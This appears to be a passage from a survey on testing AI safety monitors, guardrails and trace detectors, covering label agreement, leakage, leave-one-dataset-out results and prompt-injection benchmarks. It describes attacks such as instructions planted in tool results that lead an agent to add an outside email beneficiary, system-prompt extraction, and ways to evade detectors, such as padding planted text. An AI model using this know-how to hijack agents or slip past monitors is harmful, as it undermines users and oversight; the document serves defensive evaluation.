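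Keeping the official prompts secret only partly protects the test. The practice and official prompts come from the same pool, so a developer who tunes on the practice set still learns the style of the official set, as with a random split. Testing can also expose the official prompts, because a company that hosts its own model receives every prompt the testers send. Ghosh and colleagues list this exposure among the ways the benchmark could fail.

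### Checking the labels

One safeguard against biased labels is blind relabelling, in which a second person labels the cases without seeing the first labels or the monitor's verdicts. Cohen's kappa then measures how far the two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each applied labels at random at their usual rate. Suppose two people label 100 actions and each marks ten as harmful, but they both mark only five of the same actions. They agree on 90 of the 100, so pₒ = 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Most of the 90% agreement comes from actions that both people considered harmless.

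*ScopeJudge* (2026) shows how much disagreement between human judges matters when harm is rare. It studies AI agents that do penetration testing, which means trying to break into a client's systems with permission. Five professional testers independently judged whether each of 4,897 tool calls stayed within that permission. Only 7.7% were violations, and the average kappa between pairs of testers was 0.64, conventionally considered substantial agreement. If each tester marked about 7.7% of calls as violations, this kappa corresponds to raw agreement of about 95%. But when one tester marked a call as a violation, another would agree only about two times in three. A monitor that copied one tester perfectly would therefore seem to miss about a third of the violations another tester marked.

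A high kappa shows that labellers applied a rubric consistently, as with the relabelled AgentTrust cases. If the designers wrote the rubric, both labellers may be repeating the designers' view.

### Checking for leakage

Leakage occurs when information from the test reaches the monitor or the data used to build it. Near-duplicates are a common cause. The sentences "Delete all files in the backup folder" and "Delete all files in the archive folder" share six of their eight distinct words, an overlap of 75%. If one is in the training data, a correct verdict on the other is weak evidence of how the monitor handles unfamiliar attacks. Developers can search for such pairs automatically and remove them from the test, but a search based on shared words will miss a paraphrase such as "Wipe everything we saved last night", which shares no words with either sentence.

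Language models now write many test attacks from prompt templates, and attacks from one template can share a structure even when few words match. The SingGuard team therefore used different templates and scenario descriptions for training and test data, and removed near-duplicates. Both sets still went through the same four-stage process, and two of the seven models that voted on the test labels had also checked the training labels. A four-to-three vote was enough to keep a case, so the test can include cases on which the models were almost evenly divided.

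Leakage can happen even when the testers have no connection to a monitor's developer. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small model from Mistral detected about 97% of harmful prompts and scored well above the other monitors. Waibl and colleagues were suspicious because a modified Mistral model had written 380 of the prompts. When they had a different model paraphrase those prompts, the Mistral monitor's overall score fell to 94%, while the other monitors' scores changed little. They infer that the monitor had picked up traces of the related model in the original prompts. The other monitors' steady scores support this explanation, but the researchers did not test separately for such traces.

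*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) checks for circularity, where a model helps build a test and then takes it. Each of its 199 attacks consists of three innocent-looking programming tasks that together create a security hole. Four language models helped design the attacks, and three of them were also among the nine coding agents tested. Those three produced exploitable code in 60.1% of attacks on average, compared with 69.9% for the other six. If the attacks had been tuned to succeed against the models that helped design them, those three should have had the higher rate. But their lower rate could also mean that models resist attacks they helped design better than other models do. Steinberg and Gal claim only that they found no detectable advantage at this sample size.

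Steinberg and Gal also registered one decision rule before seeing the results. Five outside reviewers read the tasks from the 21 attacks that automated code reviewers most often missed, and judged whether they looked like ordinary work. An attack would pass only if at most one reviewer found it suspicious. Setting this limit in advance meant they could not relax it to keep an attack they liked. A similar plan for testing a monitor would specify the frozen version, the threshold, the main measure and the reasons for excluding a case.

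### Testers' incentives

A company that sells monitors benefits when its own product ranks well. Waibl and colleagues criticise the AI Guardrails Index, a comparison of 24 monitors, because its publisher sells monitors and the publisher's own products lead most of the categories. The scores may still be right, but outsiders should repeat the test before buyers rely on it.

Critics can have a commercial interest too. Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* argues that vendors' claims of 95–98% accuracy often rest on obvious attacks, and compares the situation to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Its advice that buyers hire independent specialists is sensible, but Mindgard is itself a security company that tests AI systems for customers. Mindgard also says it has bypassed every monitor it has tested, but the article doesn't give the number of monitors, the time the attacks took or their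 success rate. Readers can't check that claim any more easily than the vendors' figures.

Non-profit benchmarks also depend on the industry. Several of the AILuminate paper's authors work at Google and Meta, whose systems the benchmark grades, and sponsoring companies could choose to have their systems included in the first results. The benchmark's secret prompts and outside suppliers limit how much those companies can exploit their position.

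Researchers who do not sell monitors may still want their earlier conclusions to hold up. In 2025, Mariaccia and colleagues argued that general-purpose models detect misuse better than specialised monitors. Mariaccia then co-wrote BELLS-O, in which specialised monitors matched the best general-purpose models at spotting harmful requests and beat them at detecting prompt injection. BELLS-O acknowledges that this complicates the earlier conclusion, which is a reason to trust both papers.

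### Objections to outsiders' tests

One reasonable complaint from developers is that an outside test used the wrong threat model, meaning that it covered harms their monitor was never meant to detect. Mariaccia and colleagues gave Meta's Prompt Guard plainly worded harmful questions, and it detected none in six of 11 categories and at most 20% in any other. But Meta built Prompt Guard to find jailbreaks and injected instructions, not plain questions about topics such as building a bomb. The same objection applies to the test of AgentSpec in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*.

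Mariaccia and colleagues reply that real attackers attempt many kinds of misuse, and that testing a monitor outside its specialty shows buyers what the monitor does not cover. Such testing is useful to someone who might deploy Prompt Guard as their only protection, but it doesn't test Meta's own claim. BELLS-O handles this problem better by running each specialised monitor only on its main task.

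A second complaint is that the labels may not match what the monitor is supposed to detect. BELLS-O includes harmless questions disguised as jailbreaks and labels them harmless because answering them would hurt nobody. Lakera Guard detected 95.3% of the jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts in the same tests. A developer could argue that the monitor is supposed to detect the disguise. The testers could reply that it still blocks a user with a harmless question. Few ordinary users encode their questions or present them as elaborate role-play, so 81.9% is a poor estimate of the false alarm rate in everyday use. Reporting results for these prompts separately from those for ordinary harmless ones would let readers decide whether flagging them counts as an error.

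Outside testers may lack access to the monitor or to the right configuration. Mariaccia and colleagues could not test the monitors that Anthropic and other large AI companies use internally. In BELLS-O, Waibl and colleagues gave every general-purpose model the same prompt, which asked about harm and did not mention injected instructions. The best of these models detected 69.2% of prompt injections, while PIGuard, a specialised monitor, detected 92.1%. They acknowledge that a more suitable prompt might narrow the gap.

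A developer could blame a poor score on the testers' settings. Testers can prevent this by letting developers submit a configured monitor, including its prompt and threshold, before they see the test cases. AILuminate also requires a company that advertises its result to sell the system with the same instructions and safety features it had during the test, and the same rule would be useful for monitors.

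## Holding out whole attack families and datasets

Developers can test a trained classifier on unfamiliar attacks without recruiting outsiders by holding out a whole dataset or attack family from training. Scores are usually well below those from a random split. When a score stays almost perfect, the remaining training data is worth checking.

### How leave-one-dataset-out testing works

Suppose a developer has three datasets of 1,000 prompts each. The first contains role-play jailbreaks, all harmful. The second contains office emails, all harmless. The third contains customer-support tickets, half of which contain planted instructions.

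Cross-validation is a random split, repeated until every prompt has been in the test:

1. The developer shuffles all 3,000 prompts together and deals them into five groups of 600.
2. The developer trains a classifier on four groups and tests it on the fifth.
3. The developer repeats this with each of the other groups as the test.

Each test group has about 200 prompts from each dataset, and the classifier has trained on the other 800.

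Leave-one-dataset-out testing, or LODO, divides the same prompts by source:

1. The developer trains on the emails and tickets and tests on the jailbreaks.
2. The developer trains on the jailbreaks and tickets and tests on the emails.
3. The developer trains on the jailbreaks and emails and tests on the tickets.

A classifier that can only tell role-play from email would classify two of the three datasets perfectly in cross-validation. The third LODO run would reveal this weakness. In that run, format alone separates harmful from harmless training prompts, so the classifier may learn nothing that helps it tell a ticket with planted instructions from an ordinary one.

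In symbols, the result for dataset Dᵢ is

LODOᵢ = Metric(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ),

where f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ. If Dᵢ is entirely harmful, accuracy is the same as recall, and if it is entirely harmless, accuracy is one minus the false positive rate. AUROC needs both kinds of prompt, so testers usually pool the scores from all the runs before computing it.

### How far scores fall

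In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied LODO to 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them harmful. The datasets cover plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, planted instructions, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary harmless text. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, tested linear probes. These are simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt.

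| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, a random harmless prompt outscored a random harmful one in 0.4% of pairs under cross-validation and in 8.8% under LODO.

Part of this fall may come from pooling. Each LODO run produces a different classifier, and if one gives generally higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC is lower even when each ranks its own test prompts well. But the ranking within single datasets was often poor too. Among the six datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts, AUROC ranged from 0.994 on SafeGuard to 0.655 on BIPIA, which plants instructions in emails, code and tables.

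Six of the datasets have an official test portion, so Fomin could compare accuracy on new prompts from a familiar source with accuracy when the whole source was missing from training. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | Share harmful | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source held out | Gap in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
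| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so small gaps between them mean little, but the large ones would matter to an operator. On Mosscap, a collection of password-extraction attempts, the share of missed attacks rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. On the Enron emails, which are all harmless, the false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

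The average also hides large differences between datasets of the same type. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the Llama probe caught 90.8% of those in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. Results also varied between language models. On InjecAgent, where the planted instructions arrive in tool results, the probe caught 98.9% of attacks when applied to Llama-3.1-8B and none when applied to Qwen-3.5-2B.

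Fomin ran existing products on the same datasets. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5% of the jailbreaks and 37.3% of the planted instructions, while flagging 0.4% of harmless prompts. In Meta's private test, it had caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Fomin states that the Llama probe beats Prompt Guard 2 on planted instructions at the same false positive rate, but according to the paper's appendix, the probe caught only 20.5% of them at that rate. Of two other detectors fine-tuned to recognise prompt injection, ProtectAI's caught 8% of planted instructions, while Deepset's caught nearly all of them but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

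LODO can bias the test in either direction. Mosscap supplies nearly all the password-extraction prompts, so holding it out removes a type of attack as well as a source, which probably makes the test harder than one where only the source is new. But Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts, all of them harmless, had exact duplicates in another dataset. When a harmless dataset is held out, copies of its prompts can remain in the training data, which makes the test easier.

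### Learning where a prompt came from

One explanation for the gap is that a classifier learns to recognise datasets. This works especially well when a dataset contains only one class, as 11 of Fomin's do, because identifying the dataset then gives the label. For example, every Mosscap prompt begins with the same instructions to the model, including the secret password "LIGHTHOUSE". A classifier that treated these instructions as a sign of an attack would be right on all of Mosscap without recognising any attempt to extract the password.

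Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the dataset a prompt came from, and it was correct 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The activations therefore contain enough information to identify the source, but a probe trained to detect attacks might not use that information.

To look for such use, Fomin measured how much each feature's weight depends on any one dataset. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a model's activations as many separate signals, each ideally corresponding to one concept. If feature j has weight wⱼ in a classifier trained on everything and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ in one trained without dataset i, its retention is

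rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ).

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier, 1.9 without the emails and 0.2 without the jailbreaks. Its retention is 0.2 / 2.0 = 0.1, so nearly all its weight depends on the jailbreaks. A negative retention means the feature switched from indicating harm to indicating safety, or the reverse.

Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is at or below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off, and Llama's is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Some shortcuts were hard to spot without measuring retention. Six of Llama's 14 were active at least 1.5 times as often on harmful prompts as on harmless ones, so they would have looked like useful signs of an attack.

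However, a feature can have low retention without being an accident of formatting. A feature that responded to requests for a password would detect something real, but it would lose most of its weight without Mosscap, the dataset that accounts for the most Llama shortcuts. Deleting all 14 shortcuts changed AUROC by only 0.1 points because other features made up for them, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

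Stronger evidence comes from experiments that edit the prompts. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on one harmful and one harmless dataset at a time and got over 98% accuracy on a random split. They then had a language model rewrite the harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these prompts as harmful. When the researchers reworded the harmless versions to remove the typical phrasing, the probes correctly classified 83–100% of them as harmless.

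Vocabulary also misled the probes, which flagged 40–80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. A much simpler method that only counts words and short phrases scored 84–100% on the random splits, so a high score there didn't require recognizing harm.

Wang and colleagues trained their probes on only two datasets, which made shortcuts easy to learn. Their probes caught at most 30.5% of HarmBench when it was left out of training, compared with 42.8% for Fomin's Llama probe, which trained on many more sources. Variety in the training data probably helps, though the set-ups differ in other ways and Fomin's probe still missed more than half of HarmBench.

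### Attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard remedies. Four changed how much each dataset, attack category or class counted in training, and none of the four improved the overall LODO result. Training the classifier to discard information about the source added 0.4 points, but its effects on individual datasets varied widely between runs. Deleting Gemma's 22 shortcut features helped most, adding 0.7 points.

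Removing the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best identified the dataset improved accuracy by 21.4 points on one collection of email attacks but reduced it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, for an overall loss of 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to help detect attacks too. This is plausible because the instructions planted in InjecAgent's tool results make its attacks both dangerous and recognisable.

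In a follow-up, *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) changed the prompt instead. They added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. Under LODO on 13 benchmarks, this raised average AUROC by 3.8 points for a Llama model, 3.2 for a Gemma model and 0.6 for a Qwen model that already scored highly. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked almost as well. David and Fomin present the method as a way to rank prompts better and do not claim to have closed the gap.

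### How new is a held-out family?

Holding out an attack family is a weaker test than it appears if a similar family stays in the training data. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a classifier tested on whole types of jailbreak that were left out of its training data. It did almost perfectly on three types from one larger group, because the other two were still in the training data each time. Its performance dropped most on appeals to ethics, the type least like the rest.

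Fomin found the same effect by holding out whole categories. The Llama probe caught 71.1% of plain harmful requests when one dataset was held out at a time, but 44.6% when AdvBench and HarmBench were both held out. Detection rates for jailbreaks and planted instructions fell by about one percentage point or less, so training on one dataset in those categories had apparently done little to help the probe detect attacks from the others.

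A family can also be narrow. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines a published set of jailbreaks whose prompts all make the same request and differ mainly in the string of characters added at the end. A classifier could catch the whole family by recognising that request, so the researchers rebuilt the set with 850 different requests. An attack family with a new label does not guarantee a harder test either. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), two fine-tuned classifiers caught between 95.8% and 100% of each of six kinds of injection, which suggests that the kind of injection was not the main source of difficulty in that test.

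### AdvGuard's near-perfect result

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, report an unusually good result with whole families held out. Their monitor, AdvGuard, protects a system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. Attackers often try to extract these through many slightly different queries, so AdvGuard looks at how queries in a session relate to one another:

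1. A text classifier checks each query and blocks obvious attempts.
2. AdvGuard links each remaining query to the most similar earlier one, if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Related queries form a cluster.
3. A statistical test picks out clusters with unusually high total similarity.
4. A neural network judges each of these clusters from its pattern of links and their strengths, without reading the words.

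The researchers held out each of four attack families in turn. Recall was 100% in three tests and 99.90% in the fourth, for a mean of 99.98%, with no false positives. Each test had about 2,000 clusters, half of them attacks, so there was one miss in roughly 4,000 attacks.

There is good reason to expect some generalisation. The network never reads the text of a query, so unlike Fomin's probes, it can't memorise a tool's wording or formatting. All four families come from methods that produce many variants of a request, and AdvGuard is designed to detect that repetition. If real attackers also have to send many variants, what the network has learned should help detect them.

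But the same repetition makes the held-out family less new, because an attack tool left out of training still produces the kind of cluster the network trained on. An attacker who spread the attempt over unrelated-looking queries would be a harder test, and Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that very short sessions and stylistically varied queries may escape detection.

The harmless half of the test is a bigger problem. The researchers randomly divided one pool of harmless prompts into training, validation and test portions, and the paper does not name the pool's source. A network that has learned to recognize clusters from that pool could flag everything else and get perfect recall on any new attack family without false alarms. The 0% false positive rate therefore gives little indication of how the network would treat other kinds of harmless users.

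AdvGuard's other results support this concern. In the main tests, with no family held out, recall ranged from 91.14% to 100% and the false positive rate was as high as 3.4%. A monitor would normally do worse on unfamiliar attacks, so the held-out test was probably easier in other respects. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the main tests ran the full system on streams with nine harmless queries for every attack.

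The false positive rate also depended on the harmless conversations used. When the researchers mixed all four families into collections of real conversations, the rate was 0.10% on OASST1 and 3.40% on WildChat. Recall was 98% or higher on both. At nine harmless queries per attack, the WildChat figures give a precision of about 76%.

A better test would hold out both an attack family and a source of harmless prompts. Nayan and colleagues use eight harmless datasets elsewhere in the paper, which would give 32 combinations with the four attack families. The most useful harmless prompts would come from people who repeat a request for good reasons, such as someone revising a cover letter. Without such a test, the 99.98% is good evidence that AdvGuard detects repetitive probing by an unfamiliar tool, but weak evidence that it can distinguish such probing from unfamiliar but innocent repetition.

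### Public prompts and newly written ones

Developers can hold out only data they know about. If they bought or collected training data from the internet, it may include the public benchmarks that others later use to test the classifier. Writing new prompts is one way to avoid this problem.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models, which are language models fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe. The 1,445 prompts fell into 21 categories. Young took 1,300 from public datasets and wrote the other 145 for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

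These are accuracy figures, and the two sets have very different proportions of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones. A model that allowed every prompt would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, even though it behaved the same way on both.

Recall avoids this problem. Young does not report recall separately for the two sets, but the paper's overall figures for harmful and harmless prompts are enough to estimate it. The estimates for the new prompts are ranges because they depend on how many of the ten harmless prompts in that set each model got right. The paper's comparison covers nine of the ten models.

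| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19–26% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 47–55% |
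| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19–27% |

The three strongest models did get worse at detecting attacks, losing between 32 and 61 points of recall. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about a fifth of the attacks in both sets, so its 26-point fall in accuracy comes almost entirely from the change in the proportion of attacks.

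Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by the size of the gap, and names Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the best generaliser. But a model that flagged prompts at random would have no gap in recall. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B caught a similar share of the new attacks and correctly classified 88.0% of harmless prompts overall, compared with 65.7% for the 3.2 model. An operator would do better with the 3.3 model despite its much larger gap.

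### Whether contamination explains the difference

Young suggests that the models may have trained on the public prompts, which would inflate their public scores. This is possible, especially for Qwen3Guard, but the study provides no direct evidence about any model's training data. Young acknowledges that a change in the type of prompt could produce the same gap.

The type of prompt certainly changed. One public example is a request for a script that takes over a computer to mine cryptocurrency while avoiding detection. In one of Young's examples, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database. The first is plainly malicious, but the second could be a genuine question, and a guardrail that allows it may simply be applying a different standard from the annotators. The annotators agreed closely with one another (Cohen's kappa was 0.89), but this doesn't settle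 whether a guardrail should block such a question without more context. Young also chose styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed.

Results within the public set count against contamination as a general explanation. Across all the models, the error rate was 8.9–27.8% on the harmful categories of JailbreakBench, but 56.9% on jailbreaks that people had shared online in 2022 and 2023, which had been public for at least as long. If exposure during training were the main influence, the models should have done well on those jailbreaks too.

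Other detectors have failed on disguised attacks for reasons unrelated to leaked test data. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a detector that first scored 1.000 on F1, which combines precision and recall. On 50 new business documents, 30 of them with planted instructions, it caught no attacks and scored zero. It looked for sudden changes in writing style, and the new attacks used the same polite business tone as the text around them.

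Developers who know their training data can measure contamination directly. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) found that some of its guardrail's training data overlapped with a public benchmark. Removing the whole affected category from the test lowered recall from 80.6% to 78.4%. This drop is small compared with those in Young's study, but it applies to one model, and removing a category also changes the mix of attacks.

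A tester without access to the training data could tell the two explanations apart by writing new prompts in two styles, one as blunt as the public benchmarks and one disguised. A model that had memorised the benchmarks would do worse on both. If a model missed only the disguised prompts, the difficulty of the attacks would be the better explanation. Young's new set includes ten direct requests for dangerous help and ten open attempts to override instructions, but the paper's breakdown of errors leaves out both groups.

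## Testing trace detectors on unseen tools and a second benchmark

Trace detectors are monitors that judge a whole trace at once. They can learn shortcuts, as Fomin's prompt classifiers did, and a trace contains more possible shortcuts than a prompt, such as tool names, the order of calls and the length of results. Three papers from September and October 2026 provide a useful test case. Two researchers built a benchmark and a detector that scored almost perfectly on it, and another team then tested a copy of that detector, along with several others, on different data.

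### A benchmark and a detector from the same authors

*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) provides 12,536 synthetic traces for training and testing trace detectors. Llama-3.3-70B generated every trace, including the simulated tool results. The traces cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records, and use 103 tools, none shared between domains. In 5,536 traces the agent obeys a planted instruction, and in 1,500 it sees one and refuses. The rest are 4,000 ordinary traces and 1,500 hard negatives, which are harmless traces that resemble attacks.

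In one banking trace, a user asks to apply for a loan and check the fees. The fee lookup returns the fees and a supposed policy that sensitive information must be sent to `security-audit@usbank-external.com`, and the agent adds that address as a beneficiary. In one of the hard negatives, an email asks for a document to be sent to an audit address for approval, but the address belongs to the user's own company.

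Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, then trained a detector on these traces. The same two people therefore designed the attacks, the labels and the monitor. DriftNet works in three stages:

1. An existing language model converts the text of each step into a list of 768 numbers. The text includes the tool's name, the agent's stated reasoning, the arguments and the result.
2. Four more numbers record whether the arguments contain email addresses or links outside the user's known contacts and organisation.
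3. A small neural network reads the steps in order and estimates the probability that the agent was hijacked. It also labels each step, so that an analyst can see where the attack began.

The test was stricter than a random split. No task in the test set appeared in training, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain ran the test only once, after choosing the detector's settings on separate data. DriftNet made 26 errors in 1,722 traces, missing 12 of the 775 hijacked traces and wrongly flagging 14 of the other 947, for an F1 of 0.983. It flagged none of the 218 traces in which the agent had resisted an attack. In nine of the 12 misses, the tool result labelled as the source of the attack contained no readable instruction, so some of the errors may be due to faults in the data.

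Even so, the test traces came from the same generator as the training traces, and the benchmark paper documents several patterns that a detector could exploit. An address at `ext-audit.com` appeared in 28.9% of the tool results containing a planted instruction, and three-quarters of the hard negatives mentioned $5,000. Pinjari and Saint-Germain attribute this repetition partly to the generator's prompts, each of which included only one worked example.

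The invented users' identities also indicated which traces were hijacked. The jobs that generated different kinds of trace ran at the same time, and most of them invented their own people and companies. A lookup table that used only the user's identity correctly classified 86.1% of traces as hijacked or not, compared with 55.8% for always guessing the more common answer. The DriftNet paper repeats this warning and states that its results establish nothing about other generators or real agents.

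### An audit of eleven evaluations

Detectors are often tested on only one benchmark, as DriftNet was. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agent traces, including those in the AgentDrift and DriftNet papers. Six report no test on data from a second benchmark or source, and the other five have only a partial one. For example, the outside data used to test a detector called Trajectory Guard contained anomalies but no harmless traces, so the test could measure recall but not false alarms.

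Eight of the eleven did test a change between training and use, such as new tasks or unfamiliar types of anomaly. Only one included attackers who adapt to the detector. The audit was not a systematic review, and Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed relevant work, so it supports the narrower conclusion that tests on a second source were uncommon among the papers they found.

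They then ran such a test, training on AgentDrift and testing on the recorded AgentDojo runs. The AgentDojo set has 392 harmless traces alongside the 2,294 compromised ones. Five language models produced the runs using simulated tools, so the model that wrote the rest of each trace did not invent the tool results.

The team had to reimplement DriftNet because its code and weights had not been released. Their version leaves out the agent's stated reasoning. It reached an F1 of 0.973 on AgentDrift's held-out tasks, close to the published 0.983, although the set-ups differ. The results below are for this reimplementation, not the original DriftNet.

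### From AgentDrift to AgentDojo

The team also trained four simpler detectors. The behavioural detector uses ten summary features, such as the number of steps and the average length of tool results. The combined detector adds a count of how often the agent called each tool, and the sequence detector reads the order of the calls as well as the ten features. The word-count detector gives a weight to each word and pair of adjacent words in the trace. All figures in the table are AUROC:

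| Detector | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Behavioural | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| DriftNet reimplementation | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word-count | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift ranked AgentDojo traces better than chance. At the threshold set on AgentDrift, the combined detector flagged 22.4% of harmless AgentDojo traces and 22.5% of compromised ones, so an alert gave an analyst almost no information about whether a trace was compromised.

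The last column is a control. If a detector also failed when trained on AgentDojo, its inputs may contain too little information about the attacks there. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that the sequence detector, the reimplementation and the word-count detector had the information available, but that what these detectors had learned from AgentDrift did not carry over. The behavioural detector scored 0.741, below the 0.80 that the researchers had set as a reasonable score, so its features may be weak. The combined detector also fell just short of 0.80.

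The control may make detection look easier than it is, because its test traces involved new user tasks but the attackers' goals could have appeared in training. When the researchers held out the attackers' goals instead, the three detectors that do not read the text scored only 0.645 to 0.719. They had probably learned some of the tool calls associated with particular goals.

The choice of harmless cases also affects the result. When the researchers counted AgentDojo's unsuccessful attacks as harmless too, the transferred detectors scored between 0.572 and 0.645. This apparent partial success arose because the detectors gave unsuccessful attacks lower scores than ordinary runs. They still could not tell compromised traces from ordinary ones.

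The experiment is also limited to one pair of benchmarks in one direction, and GPT-4o produced 81.3% of the compromised AgentDojo traces. Reweighting the traces to correct for this imbalance left the combined detector at 0.486, so the mix of models does not explain its failure. The researchers also finished the analysis plan for this comparison after they knew the results. That matters for borderline judgments, such as the one about the combined detector, but it could hardly have made a useful detector score 0.48.

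### Templates in one benchmark and fixed strings in the other

The word-count detector helps explain how a detector can be nearly perfect on one benchmark and useless on another. It can't follow a sequence of events beyond adjacent words, yet it scored 0.999 on AgentDrift because the generator used a different template for each kind of trace. The token "2026" appeared in 74.2% of ordinary training traces and 84.8% of those with resisted attacks, but in only 4.6% of hijacked ones, so it became the detector's strongest sign of safety. Since the year has no bearing on whether an agent is safe, there is no reason to expect the same association on AgentDojo.

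This result weakens the AgentDrift paper's claim that nearly half the attacks could be found only by modelling the sequence of behaviour. Pinjari and Saint-Germain based that claim on a simple classifier with six features, including suspicious keywords and outside recipients, which caught 55.4% of attacks. But a test of six chosen features could still miss other shortcuts, and the word-count detector found enough of them to separate the classes almost completely.

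The templates were also difficult to remove. Masking the invented users' details, anonymising names or deleting digits changed the word-count detector's AUROC by at most 0.001, because many other words carried the same information. The leak that Pinjari and Saint-Germain had warned about was real, but closing it did not make the benchmark hard. When the researchers divided AgentDrift so that no invented user or company appeared in both training and test data, they found no clear drop in any detector's performance.

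In AgentDojo, five fixed attack strings occur in 99.6% of the compromised traces and in none of the harmless ones. A rule that searches for those strings gets an AUROC of 0.998 without considering what the agent did. The strings also occur in 94.7% of the unsuccessful attacks. The word-count detector's 0.996 on AgentDojo therefore mainly reflects its ability to recognise an attack's presence, and an attacker who used other words would evade it.

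Neither benchmark's text cues help on the other, which explains why the word-count detector failed and probably why the DriftNet reimplementation did too. The remaining detectors do not read the text, but they had a different shortcut in the length of tool results. In AgentDrift, hijacked traces tend to have shorter tool results, even in steps before the attack, which suggests that the generator is responsible. In AgentDojo, compromised traces have slightly longer results on average.

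An attacker can also manipulate this cue, because the planted text is part of a tool result. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut the combined detector's recall on AgentDrift from 77.1% to 3.3%, and the reimplementation's from 79.6% to 53.1%. The researchers did not check whether the longer attacks would still fool an agent.

Besides these cues, the two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks and definitions of a compromise, and any of these differences could have caused the failure. Abbasi and colleagues say their design can't show which one did. A further experiment would have to change one difference at a time.

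### Tool coverage and the reversal of rankings

One of those differences is easy to measure. Only seven of AgentDojo's 67 tools appear in AgentDrift. The researchers define tool coverage as the share of tool calls in a test set whose tool the detector has seen in harmless training traces:

κ(D; V) = Σ_τ Σₜ 1[aₜ ∈ V] / Σ_τ m(τ)

Here D is the test set, τ is a trace in it, m(τ) is the number of tool calls in τ, and aₜ is the tool used in call t. V is the set of tools in the harmless training traces. The term in square brackets equals 1 if the tool is in V and 0 if it is not. If three test traces contain four calls each, and nine of the 12 calls use tools in V, coverage is 75%. Coverage was 7.5% when the researchers moved from AgentDrift to AgentDojo.

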